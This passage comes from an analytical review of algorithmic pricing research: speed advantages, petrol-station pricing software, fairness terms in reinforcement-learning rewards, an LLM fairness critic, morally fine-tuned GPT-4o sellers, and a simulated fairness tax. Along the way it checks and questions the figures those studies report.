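This profit is highest at a price of 1.50, and seller 2 replies with 1.25. If seller 1 cut its price to 1.125 and seller 2 stayed at 1.25, seller 1 would sell more and its profit would rise from 1.125 to 1.27. But seller 2 would cut its own price to about 1.06, and seller 1 would earn only 1.05. Seller 2 only has to respond in its own interest before many buyers have bought; it doesn't have to punish anyone or think about the future.

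The result depends on how soon the faster seller can react:

| When the faster seller reacts | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed as its rival | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway through the week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 | 1.34 |

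In the last row, the faster seller earns more than half the monopoly profit, and the collusion index is 0.69 even though the sellers are not colluding. Jain's fairness index is still 0.97.

The slower seller earns less than its rival, but it would earn even less if it repriced as fast as its rival does. Prices would then return to 1, and its profit would fall from 1.13 to 1. A slow retailer may therefore have good reason not to buy faster software.

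Equal speed doesn't guarantee low prices if both sellers commit to rules that depend on each other's price. If each seller's software charges 1 plus a third of the rival's price, both charge 1.50, the monopoly price. If one seller switched to a fixed price of 1.20, its rival's price would fall only to 1.40, and the seller that switched would earn 1.44 instead of 1.50. Many other pairs of rules are also stable, so the model doesn't predict that sellers will find this one. Neither rule includes a severe punishment for undercutting, and a regulator who read the code might see only two shops responding to each other's prices.

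### Who gains and who pays

To estimate the effect in the allergy market, Brown and MacKay fitted a five-seller version of the model to the retailers' average prices and market shares. They then calculated what each retailer would charge if all five set prices at the same time. The table shows how much unequal speed changes each retailer's results compared with that case.

| Retailer | Price | Market share | Profit |
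|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.5% | +11.4% | +22.0% |
| B | +10.1% | −12.4% | +6.4% |
| C | +5.1% | +1.3% | +11.1% |
| D | +1.9% | +2.0% | +4.5% |
| E | +1.7% | +1.8% | +3.8% |

Average prices are 5.2 percent higher, total profit is 9.6 percent higher and consumer surplus is 4.1 percent lower. If the same held for all the personal care products these retailers sell online, worth about $6 billion a year, buyers would lose about $300 million a year.

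Retailer A earns about half of the extra profit. B's customers pay about half of the extra cost, because B competes most closely with A and raises its price the most, expecting A to undercut it. All five sellers gain, and Jain's index for their profits falls only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.94.

These effects come from a model, since nobody observed the same retailers pricing at equal speed. In the model, differences in speed explain little of the price gap between A and E. E charges 32 percent more than A with unequal speeds and would charge 36 percent more with equal speeds. The model attributes E's higher prices mainly to the many customers who don't consider another online shop. Unequal speeds do widen the gap between A and B, from 2 to 8 percent.

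The 5.2 percent may be too high. Brown and MacKay assume that fast retailers react before slower ones have made many sales, but in their data the reaction to D's price changes took two or three days. In the two-seller example, a delay of two days out of seven would lower the slower seller's price from 1.50 to 1.31. Brown and MacKay also had no sales figures, so they estimated market shares from Google searches, and they assumed that all five retailers had the same costs. They tested shipping costs and found no sign that these explain the price differences, but a retailer could also charge less because it pays less for its stock.

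### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

In the speed model, one fast seller is enough to raise prices. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that when two or three German petrol stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software.

German fuel stations must report each price change within a minute. Assad and colleagues used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, which covers the arrival of new pricing software in 2017. In a detailed 2021 version of the study, they compared 1,307 postcodes with exactly two stations. Margins did not change if only one station adopted the software, but if both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. Average margins did not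 change significantly at stations that adopted the software but had no competitor in their postcode. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, since better forecasts of demand or costs should have helped those stations too.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which has varied between accounts of the research. It was 28 percent in a 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, and 30 percent in a 2024 webinar by one of them for the Marketing Science Institute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), which summarizes the version accepted for publication, gives almost 40 percent for markets with two or three stations.

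Two other findings suggest retaliation rather than speed alone. Once both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which would fit software that slowly learns that undercutting is unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues' simulated agents had learned something similar.

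### How the researchers identified adopters

The researchers had no list of stations that used the software. Such information is rarely available, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. The 2021 version tracked three measures: how many times a day the price changed, how large the changes were and how quickly the station responded to rivals. For each measure, a statistical test picked the week with the sharpest break between earlier and later behaviour. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if two of its three breaks fell within four weeks of each other.

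About 30 percent of stations met this test. The accepted version replaced the size of price changes with responses to oil prices and the weather, and the share fell to about 20 percent. The method is clearly imprecise, since changing the signs used to identify adopters can cut the number identified by a third.

Some matches will also be accidental. If a station's three breaks fell at random over two years, two would be within four weeks of each other about a fifth of the time. But most of the matches fall in mid-2017, when trade publications said the software had become widely available, and chance would not produce that cluster. However, the evidence on availability is not all consistent. A trade magazine reported that a2i Systems, a Danish vendor, was selling its software in Germany that summer, but the company told the researchers it had never been active there.

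Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins, such as having better managers. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. This works if a brand's head office affects margins only by encouraging its stations to use the software. If head office introduced a new pricing policy at the same time, the software's estimated effect could include the effect of that policy. But such a policy would probably also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, and margins at those stations didn't rise.

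Even if every adopter were correctly identified, the price records wouldn't show which algorithm each one used. Two adopters in the same town might have bought the same product or competing ones, and the data can't distinguish these cases. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend a census of petrol-pricing software. The researchers also lacked sales volumes, so they could measure the margin per litre but not how evenly stations divided the profit.

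### A petrol chain that lost its price data

*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, July 2025) provides a closer test of the speed model. It studies what happened in Melbourne, a decade before the paper appeared, when one large petrol retailer could no longer follow its rivals' prices closely.

Five large petrol retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a service that let them see the prices at all of each other's stations, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. Australia's competition authority alleged that this helped them coordinate. In a December 2015 settlement, Coles agreed to leave the service for five years, while the other four stayed. Informed Sources then sent people to check Coles's prices. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), they collected one price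 a day from three-quarters of its stations. The other four retailers could therefore still follow Coles's prices much better than Coles could follow theirs.

| | Coles | The other four retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin, Australian cents per litre | +5.9 | +3.4 |
| Change in market share | −33% | +45% on average |
| Change in average daily profit | +4% | +38% to +77% |

Byrne and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 50 percent. Coles's margin rose by about half but its market share fell by a third, so its profit barely changed (1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1). Coles also began changing its prices less often than its rivals. As in the two-seller example, the slower seller raised its price the most and gained the least, and buyers paid for the sellers' gains. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the retailers' combined profit rose by A$33 million a year.

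This is stronger evidence than the price gaps between online retailers, because the settlement changed one firm's access to information on a known date. The profit figures are less certain than the margins, since they depend on a model of where drivers buy petrol. Coles lost data rather than software, so the study supports the pricing model's account of speed but doesn't test a particular kind of pricing agent.

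Restoring equal access would not necessarily help buyers either. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes later work by Byrne on seven years of Melbourne prices. That work found that retailers had used the shared data to coordinate, raising margins by about 30 percent. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, a follow-up to the Coles study, that removing only one retailer from such a service may not stop coordination. Liverpool's account of the continuing work suggests that removing more than one might stop it.

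### Small sellers and marketplaces

Small online sellers can buy faster pricing software too. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) cites one vendor whose basic service updates prices every hour and whose premium service reacts to competitors within 90 seconds. A small seller may still face a much larger rival with its own software. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon automatically reacts to price changes by other online shops and by sellers on its own marketplace.

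The 2025 paper shows how a fast seller could leave a slower one with less of the gain. In the earlier model, the fast seller makes its best reply to whatever the rival charges. In the 2025 model, it also commits to a rule for many periods. It keeps its price steady as long as the rival charges a high target price, and undercuts sharply if the rival charges anything else. The rival needs no foresight to stay at the target, because it loses sales almost at once if it departs.

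In the two-seller example, a fast seller that reacts immediately and never revises its rule could hold its own price at about 1.34 while the slower seller charges 1.66. The slower seller would still earn 1.13, because that is the most it could earn by ignoring the target. The fast seller's profit would rise from 1.56 to 1.77, above the 1.50 it would get from an even split of the monopoly profit. Buyers would pay 1.45 on average, up from 1.34. Brown and MacKay find that buyers in some markets can end up worse off than under full collusion. Their simulations reach the same outcome quickly when the slower seller uses a simple learning rule.

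These results are theoretical, but some sellers do appear to follow lasting rules. Brown and MacKay cite Musolff's work on independent Amazon sellers, some of whom use software that repeatedly undercuts a rival and then returns to a higher price. A marketplace can influence how common this behaviour is because it decides how often sellers may change prices and what software they may connect. In the 2025 model, a marketplace can raise its sellers' earnings by letting some of them change prices faster than others. If it also sells its own products, it has a reason to keep the speed advantage for itself.

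It is harder to find out whether small sellers lose money in practice. Researchers can collect posted prices from a marketplace and see that a faster rival undercut a small shop, but they usually can't see the shop's costs, its sales or the fee it pays for its software. In the two-seller example, the slower seller is undercut all the time and still earns more than it would if both sellers were equally fast.

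## Training pricing agents to value fairness

Most of the pricing agents described so far pursue profit or revenue, so any fairness in their markets is a by-product. A designer can instead add a fairness score to the reward that an agent learns to maximise:

$$R_i = \pi_i + \lambda F$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the seller's profit and $F$ is a fairness score, usually between 0 and 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much profit the agent will give up for a fairer result. At a weight of 0.5, the agent will give up as much as 0.05 units of profit to raise the score by 0.1. The learning algorithm doesn't have to change.

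The effect on buyers depends on what the fairness score $F$ measures. In the earlier four-seller example, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains 0.14 in profit, while Jain's index falls by 0.38. If $F$ is Jain's index, that cut lowers the seller's reward whenever the weight on $F$ is above about 0.37 (0.14 ÷ 0.38), so the fairness term would discourage a price cut that helps buyers. Smaller cuts could still raise the reward, because the index barely falls as long as profits stay nearly equal. If $F$ were consumer surplus, which the cut raises, the term would encourage the cut.

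Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018) ran an early trial of fairness among buyers in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*. One seller learned prices for four simulated groups of customers. Its reward combined a term for price with one for evenness across the groups, measured by a version of Jain's index. The researchers varied the weights and the level of fairness the seller aimed for.

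| What the reward included | Fairness | Expected revenue | Average price for groups 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 0.62 | 2,485 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
| Both, fairness target 0.75 | 0.76 | 2,249 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Both, fairness target 0.90 | 0.88 | 2,031 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
| Fairness only | 0.99 | 995 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |

Raising fairness from 0.62 to 0.88 cost the seller about 18 percent of its revenue. Nearly all the benefit went to groups 3 and 4, which had been paying the most. When the reward included only fairness, group 2 paid 45 percent more than before, so more even prices were not better for everyone. The customers were also artificial. Group 3 became more willing to buy as the price rose, and group 4 ignored price altogether. There was only one seller, so no rival could take advantage of its fairer pricing.

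A designer can also subtract a penalty for unfairness from the reward. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalised the gap in average reward between two groups of agents, counting both past and expected rewards. The penalty made outcomes fairer but less efficient in a berry-harvesting game and a hospital simulation. A designer can instead leave the reward unchanged. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) compares building fairness into the demand estimate with adding it afterwards, when the software uses that estimate to choose a price.

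### A language model as fairness critic

Hand-written fairness rules can fail when a market changes. In June 2025, Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues proposed in *FairMarket-RL* that a language model judge the fairness of each round of trading instead. They tested this in a simulated electricity market with two sellers and one buyer.

At the start of each episode, seller 1 has between 8 and 25 units, seller 2 has between 10 and 30, and the buyer wants between 20 and 50. Each seller offers a quantity at a whole-number price from 1 to 10, without seeing the other's offer, and the buyer decides how much to take from each. The program then sends the language model a summary of prices, sales, profits, unsold stock and unmet demand. The model returns two scores between 0 and 1, one for fairness to the buyer ($FTB$) and one for fairness between sellers ($FBS$). All three agents learn with separate copies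 of PPO. Seller $i$'s reward is

$$R_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i - \alpha D - \beta I_i + \lambda_{buy}\, w_B\, FTB + \lambda_{peer}\, w_P\, FBS\,\frac{q_i}{q_1+q_2}$$

The first term is profit on the $q_i$ units sold. The next two are penalties for the buyer's unmet demand $D$ and the seller's own unsold stock $I_i$. The constants $w_B$ and $w_P$ set the size of the two fairness bonuses. The weights $\lambda_{buy}$ and $\lambda_{peer}$ rise from 0 to 1 during training so that the agents can learn to trade profitably first. In the published schedule, the buyer weight rises over the first 4,000 of the 20,000 episodes, and the peer weight rises between episodes 6,000 and 16,000.

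The peer bonus is meant to keep the sellers equal, but each seller receives it in proportion to the units it sells. If the two sellers split sales evenly and the critic's score is 0.90, each gets a bonus of 0.45 times $w_P$. If one seller then increases its share to 60 percent and the score drops to 0.80, its bonus rises to 0.48 times $w_P$ and its rival's falls to 0.32 times $w_P$. At that share, the larger seller's bonus would fall below its original 0.45 times $w_P$ only if the score dropped below 0.75. If the critic scored sales by Jain's index, a seller's bonus would be highest when it made 71 percent of all sales. Giving both sellers the same bonus would remove this incentive to dominate.

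### Checking the reported results

Over the last 2,000 episodes, the average scores were 0.88 for fairness to the buyer and 0.87 for fairness between sellers. Both sellers had margins of 24 to 26 percent. When Jadhav and colleagues trained agents with both fairness weights set to zero, the scores levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.40, and seller 2 earned roughly 35 percent more than seller 1. The team concludes that the critic's feedback is essential.

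The same critic trained and graded the agents, and agents usually score well on the measure they were trained on, whether or not they would on another. The profit gap suggests that another measure might well give a different result. For two sellers earning 1.35 and 1, Jain's index is 0.98. The critic's score also takes account of margins and shares of sales, and average profits can hide wide gaps within single episodes. Even so, a critic score of 0.40 clearly isn't equivalent to 0.40 on Jain's index.

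Some of that profit gap may not be unfair either. Seller 2 has 20 units on average and seller 1 has 16.5, and both have the same unit cost. If both sold everything at the same margin, seller 2 would earn 21 percent more because it had more to sell. To equalise profits, it would have to hold back stock or charge less than its rival.

The demand figures have a more serious problem. Jadhav and colleagues report that the buyer got everything it wanted in 92.1 percent of episodes. If each episode draws the three amounts independently, with every whole number in a range equally likely, there are 18 × 21 × 31 = 11,718 combinations. The sellers' combined stock covers demand in only 6,581 of them, so no pricing policy could meet the buyer's full demand in more than 56.2 percent of episodes on average.

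The figure is still too high under a looser definition of success, because the sellers' stock could cover at most 88 percent of all units demanded, or 90 percent if we calculate the share for each episode and then average. The evaluation may have used different ranges or counted an episode as successful when the buyer bought everything on offer.

The timing doesn't fit either. The team says the sellers' rewards converged around episode 4,500, when the peer weight reached full strength, but on the published schedule that weight was still zero at that point. If the schedule is correct, something other than the peer bonus made the rewards converge.

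The run without the critic is also a limited comparison, because its sellers were still penalised for unmet demand and so weren't ordinary profit-maximisers. The study doesn't test a simple formula in place of the critic, so it gives no evidence that a language model is needed.

In August 2025 the same team published a larger trial, *Scalable Fairness Shaping* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues), which simulated communities where households with solar panels sell power to their neighbours. In a community with ten such households and three that only buy, Jain's index was above 0.90 in about two-thirds of hours and never below 0.70. This is better evidence than the critic's own scores, but the study did not include a run without the critic for comparison.

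The money figures for that community also look wrong. The ten households with panels reportedly made an average net profit of $160 each over 90 days, or $1,600 in total. But neighbours and the grid together traded 4,220 kWh in that time, which would be worth only $1,266 even at 30 cents per kWh, the highest price on the sellers' default menu.

### A fair seller among profit-maximisers

In both electricity studies, every seller learns from the same kind of fairness bonus. The bonus exists only in training, so it earns a real seller no money. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect a profit-maximising firm to consider fairness voluntarily, and proposes a tax instead. But a seller might adopt a fair agent if doing so cost little or even raised its profit.

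Whether training an agent to value fairness is profitable depends on whom the agent favours, as Brown and MacKay's two-seller example can show. Suppose that seller 2 maximises its own profit, while seller 1 maximises its own profit plus half of either seller 2's profit or consumer surplus. The table shows where prices settle if both sellers set them at the same time.

| What seller 1 values | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Average price paid |
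|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own profit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Its own profit and its rival's | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Its own profit and consumer surplus | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A seller trained to value its rival's interests earns 12 percent more than it would if trained to value only its own, because its high price leads the rival to charge more too, at buyers' expense. A seller trained to value buyers' interests loses 28 percent of its profit. Its profit-maximising rival does even worse, so the fair seller wouldn't necessarily be the first to go out of business, but its owner would have a clear reason to replace the software.

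Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested a related question with language models. They trained two versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on 400 worked examples each. The examples came from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The rational version learned to maximise its own payoff. The moral version learned to ask as well what it would earn if the other player acted the same way. For a seller charging $p$ that expects its rival to charge $r$, this preference is

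$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(p, r) + \kappa\,\pi(p, p)$$

The moral weight $\kappa$ was 0.5. Lu and colleagues distinguish this moral concern from a concern for fairness or for other people's payoffs, and it has no term for buyers.

They then placed the agents in the two-seller logit market for 300 rounds, with about three runs for each pairing. They adapted Fish and colleagues' two prompts, one stressing long-run profit and the other undercutting. The paper shows profits only in plots, so the profits below are calculated from the average prices using the demand formula. Each seller earns 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

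| Seller and rival | Price, profit prompt | Profit, profit prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Profit, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o against itself | 1.84 | 0.332 | 1.53 | 0.245 |
| Rational against rational | 1.73 | 0.311 | 1.48 | 0.224 |
| Moral against moral | 1.64 | 0.286 | 1.44 | 0.207 |
| Rational against moral | 1.66 | 0.305 | 1.48 | 0.230 |
| Moral against rational | 1.68 | 0.285 | 1.49 | 0.227 |

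With the profit prompt, a seller earns more by choosing the rational agent, whichever agent its rival uses. Against a rational rival, choosing the moral agent loses the seller about 8 percent of its profit. Against a moral rival, the rational agent earns about 7 percent more than the moral agent would. When one of two rational sellers switches to the moral agent, consumer surplus rises by 0.049 and the sellers together lose 0.032, with most of that loss falling on the seller that switched.

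The moral agent lost because it charged slightly more than its rational rival and rarely changed its price, which let the rival undercut it. DeepSeek sellers undercut Gemini sellers in much the same way in Lee's experiment.

The result with the undercutting prompt is less discouraging. Against a rational rival, the moral agent earned about as much as a rational agent would have. The difference of 0.003 is far too small to interpret with so few runs, but the similar earnings suggest that a moral agent can do about as well as a rational one when prices are already close to competitive.

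It isn't clear that the moral preference itself caused the lower prices. If every seller charged the same, each would earn most at the monopoly price, so an agent that asks what would happen if its rival did likewise should want to charge more, not less. For two identical sellers with a moral weight of 0.5, the equilibrium in a single period satisfies

$$p - c = \frac{\mu}{1 - 1.5\,q}$$

In this market, the formula gives a price of 1.71, well above the competitive 1.47. Lu and colleagues describe the moral pair's price of 1.44 as consistent with its training, but the formula predicts a price above the competitive level, not below it. What the agents learned from the Prisoner's Dilemma may have carried over to pricing in a way the formula doesn't capture.

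The training didn't fully instil the intended preferences either. The researchers estimated the moral weight from the agents' choices in simple games and got 0.41 for the moral agent and 0.17 for the rational one, which should have had a weight of zero. The prompt also affected prices more than the training did. Switching from the profit prompt to the undercutting prompt lowered the moral pair's average price by 0.20, while replacing two rational agents with two moral ones under the profit prompt lowered the average price by only 0.09. An owner could therefore undo much of the effect of moral training with a few sentences in the prompt.

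### Proportional fairness

A reward can also combine agents' payoffs in a way that gives more weight to those who have least. At the AAMAS conference in May 2026, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, presented an objective based on proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications. Each agent maximises

$$J_i = \log V_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

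Here $V_i$ is the agent's own expected total reward and $\alpha$ is the weight on everyone else's. With logarithms, a 10 percent gain counts equally whether the agent is rich or poor. Suppose two agents have 5 and 1, and the richer one gives 1 to the poorer. Their total stays at 6, but the sum of their logarithms rises from 1.61 to 2.08. The objective is undefined for losses, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

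Xu and colleagues tested a proportional-fairness objective in CleanUp, a game in which seven agents collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a nearby river. Agents with this objective, at a weight of 1, collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. When agents instead maximised the group's total, they collected only about 40 apples, and two agents picked nearly all of them, giving a Gini coefficient near 0.8.

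The agents trained to aim for the largest total had learned poorly, since agents that truly maximised it would collect at least as many apples as any other group. Their result therefore doesn't show that the aim itself is wasteful. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents learned poorly because each received credit for apples that others had picked, whatever it did itself. In a separate comparison of weights, 0.7 produced the most apples, and 1 did worse than any lower weight they tried.

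CleanUp has no buyers, and cooperation there helps everyone. Between competing sellers, cooperation can mean keeping prices high. The paper derives the weight needed to make cooperation stable between two agents:

$$\alpha = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

An agent's payoff is $R$ when both cooperate, $T$ when it betrays a cooperator, and $S$ when it is the one betrayed. If the two sellers in the logit market can charge only the monopoly or the competitive price, $R$ is 0.337, $T$ is 0.368 and $S$ is 0.118. A weight of just 0.08 is then enough to sustain the monopoly price without any threat of retaliation.

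If sellers could choose any price, they would reach the monopoly outcome only at a weight of 1, and lower weights would lead to prices between the competitive and monopoly levels. At 0.5, both sellers would charge 1.71, the same price as under the moral preference, and Jain's index would be 1. They would capture almost three-quarters of the available excess profit, and consumer surplus would be 30 percent lower than under competition.

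All the agents in CleanUp shared the same objective, so the experiment doesn't show how a lone fair agent would do. In Brown and MacKay's example, a single seller with a weight of 0.5 would charge 1.32, and its profit-maximising rival would charge 1.16. They would earn 1.11 and 1.34, compared with 1 each if both maximised profit. A seller could therefore profit from adopting proportional fairness on its own, but buyers would pay 23 percent more on average. To protect them, the designer would have to include consumer surplus in the objective too.

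## A tax on unfair pricing in simulated insurance and credit markets

A regulator can make unfair pricing expensive even for sellers that don't care about fairness. In June 2025, Jesse Thibodeau and four colleagues simulated such a policy in two markets in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*. The simulated firms charge different prices to high-, middle- and low-income buyers, and the regulator taxes a firm more heavily the more its mix of customers differs from the population. The tax made access more equal in both markets, but in one it also left more people without the product.

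### The simulated markets

Two insurers sell health cover in the first market, and five lenders offer credit in the second. Each market has 1,000 potential buyers, of whom 200 have high incomes, 520 have middle incomes and 280 have low incomes. Every firm sets a price for each income group, and buyers then choose a firm or opt out according to a logit formula. Thibodeau and colleagues assume that low-income buyers have more medical claims and default on more loans, which makes them the most expensive group to serve. Low-income buyers are also the most sensitive to price in insurance. In credit, high-income buyers are the most sensitive because they can pay cash or borrow elsewhere.

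Only the regulator learns, using soft actor-critic, the method behind MASAC, to try out tax schedules and keep the ones that raise its score. The firms know exactly how each group responds to price, and an optimisation routine computes their most profitable prices, given the tax and their rivals' prices. The results therefore concern well-informed firms that maximise profit. Pricing agents that learn by trial and error might take a long time to respond to such a tax, or might respond differently.

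### From each firm's gap to the market's gap

A firm's gap is the largest difference between any two income groups in the share that buys from it. If an insurer sells to 50 percent of high-income people and 40 percent of low-income people, with the middle group in between, its gap is 0.10. The market's gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share that opts out. Subtracting either gap from 1 gives a fairness score.

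The regulator wants to reduce the market's gap, but no single firm controls it. Thibodeau and colleagues therefore prove that limiting every firm's gap also limits the market's. Let $s_{j,A}$ be the share of group A that buys from firm $j$. Whoever doesn't buy from one of the $n$ firms opts out, so group A's opt-out rate is

$$o_A = 1 - (s_{1,A} + s_{2,A} + \dots + s_{n,A})$$

Subtracting group B's opt-out rate from group A's cancels the 1s and leaves the sum of the differences between the two groups at each firm. A sum can't be larger in size than the sizes of its parts added together. If no firm's gap exceeds $e$, then

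$$|o_A - o_B| \le |s_{1,A}-s_{1,B}| + \dots + |s_{n,A}-s_{n,B}| \le n e$$

If two firms each have a gap of at most 0.1, the two groups' opt-out rates can differ by at most 0.2. They reach that limit if the first firm serves 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and the second serves 40 percent of A and 30 percent of B, since 10 percent of A and 30 percent of B then opt out. If the second firm instead serves 30 percent of A and 40 percent of B, 20 percent of each group opts out and the market's gap is zero.

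The second case shows that a fair market can contain unfair firms. In an extreme version, one firm serves only group A and the other serves only group B. A firm can also get a perfect score while serving almost nobody, if it turns every group away equally.

The limit is close to exact in the insurance simulation but useless in the credit one. When the researchers trained a regulator to maximise fairness alone, both insurers had gaps of 0.053, which put the limit at 0.106, and the actual market gap was 0.105. The largest gap among the five lenders was 0.237, which put the limit at 1.185, but opt-out rates can't differ by more than 1. The actual gap was 0.209, probably because some lenders favoured one group and some favoured another.

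Thibodeau and colleagues also derive a limit that holds with high probability if the firms' differences are independent. At 95 percent confidence, it is stricter than the simple limit only in markets with eight or more firms. The derivation also requires the differences to average zero, but both insurers appear to underserve the same group.

### What the regulator taxes and what it maximises

The tax schedule divides the fairness scale into 20 brackets, each 0.05 wide and with its own tax rate. In the regulator's starting schedule, the rate falls by five percentage points per bracket, from 95 percent for the least fair firms to zero for the fairest. A firm with a fairness score of 0.82 pays 15 percent of its profit, and one with a score of 0.92 pays 5 percent.

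Within a bracket, the tax has no effect on prices, because the prices that maximise a firm's profit also maximise 85 percent of it. The firm has an incentive to become fairer only if doing so moves it to a better bracket. A firm that earns 100 at a score of 0.82 keeps 85. If it can reach 0.92, it keeps more than 85 as long as its profit before tax stays above 89.5, so it would give up as much as a tenth of its pre-tax profit to get there.

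The regulator chooses the rates that maximise this score:

$$W = \text{average profit after tax} \times \text{market fairness}$$

The score also includes a penalty for departing from the starting schedule, which keeps the rates sensible in brackets that firms rarely reach. It excludes consumer surplus and tax revenue. An earlier version of the project, described in *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, 2024), spent the revenue on subsidies for under-represented groups. The later version has no subsidies, so any tax that firms pay lowers the score.

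### Whether both sides win

The table compares the free market, the simple schedule (the fixed tax), the schedule the regulator learned, and full collusion. Profit is shown after tax, as a share of the profit under full collusion.

| Market | Measure | Free market | Fixed tax | Learned tax | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Profit | 0.697 | 0.642 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Insurance | Fairness | 0.821 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.851 |
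| Insurance | Opt-out rate | 13.7% | 12.0% | 12.1% | 33.5% |
| Insurance | Regulator's score | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.851 |
| Credit | Profit | 0.630 | 0.551 | 0.622 | 1 |
| Credit | Fairness | 0.660 | 0.712 | 0.767 | 0.709 |
| Credit | Opt-out rate | 17.3% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 39.5% |
| Credit | Regulator's score | 0.416 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.709 |

Thibodeau and colleagues describe the result as a win-win, and the insurance figures appear to support this. Compared with the free market, the learned tax raised profit by 1.4 percent and fairness from 0.821 to 0.895, and fewer people went without cover. In credit, profit fell by 1.3 percent, a modest loss given that fairness rose from 0.660 to 0.767. But the opt-out rate, the share of people who ended up without a loan, rose from 17.3 to 21.8 percent.

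In both markets, low-income people opted out less often under the learned tax than under the free market, while middle- and high-income people opted out more often. In credit, the overall opt-out rate rose by 4.5 points even though the low-income rate fell, so the rate in the other two groups must have risen by more than 6 points on average.

Under logit demand, opt-out rates also indicate who gained and who lost. If $\beta$ is a group's sensitivity to price and $o$ is its opt-out rate, consumer surplus per person is

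$$CS = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln o$$

A group's surplus therefore falls whenever its opt-out rate rises. The 280 low-income buyers gained in both markets and the other 720 lost, even in insurance, where the overall opt-out rate fell. The losses can also be larger than the gains in money terms. With the insurance settings, a rise in the high-income opt-out rate from 5 to 6 percent would cost each person in that group 0.73, while a fall in the low-income rate from 30 to 25 percent would give each low-income person 0.22. A regulator may reasonably decide that the smaller sum matters more to someone on a low income, but that is a case for redistribution and hardly shows that buyers in general are better off.

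The fixed tax looks better than its scores suggest. In insurance, the fixed and learned taxes had almost the same opt-out rate and equal fairness, which matched the highest level the fairness-only regulator could reach. Thibodeau and colleagues explain that prices were similar under both taxes and that the learned tax scored higher because it let firms keep more profit. A government that could use the revenue might well prefer the fixed tax.

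In credit, the fixed tax was fairer than the free market and left fewer people without a loan, but it scored lower. Counting the tax revenue would have reversed that ranking if the tax took more than about 6 percent of lenders' profit on average. It probably took more than that, because only lenders with fairness scores of 0.90 or more pay 5 percent or less, and only one of the five lenders reached 0.90 even under the regulator that pursued fairness alone.

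### Equality by excluding everyone

Collusion scored higher on fairness than the free market in both simulations, at 0.851 against 0.821 in insurance and 0.709 against 0.660 in credit. It also more than doubled the opt-out rates. High prices drove out people in every income group, and the groups' opt-out rates moved closer together as they rose. For example, if two groups opt out at 10 and 30 percent, the market's fairness is 0.80, but it rises to 0.90 if higher prices push those rates to 85 and 95 percent.

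Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but it affects the regulator's score as well as the fairness measure. Collusion has the highest score in both markets, by a wide margin. At the profits it produced, the learned tax would score only 0.707 in insurance and 0.622 in credit even with perfect fairness, compared with 0.851 and 0.709 for collusion. A regulator that could choose any policy would therefore get a higher score by permitting collusion than by levying the tax.

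They suggest measuring the gap in consumer surplus between groups instead. That would account for how much buyers benefit, but it has the same weakness, because the gap also shrinks to zero if prices are so high that nobody buys. To avoid rewarding exclusion, the score would have to include the level of consumer surplus as well as the gap.

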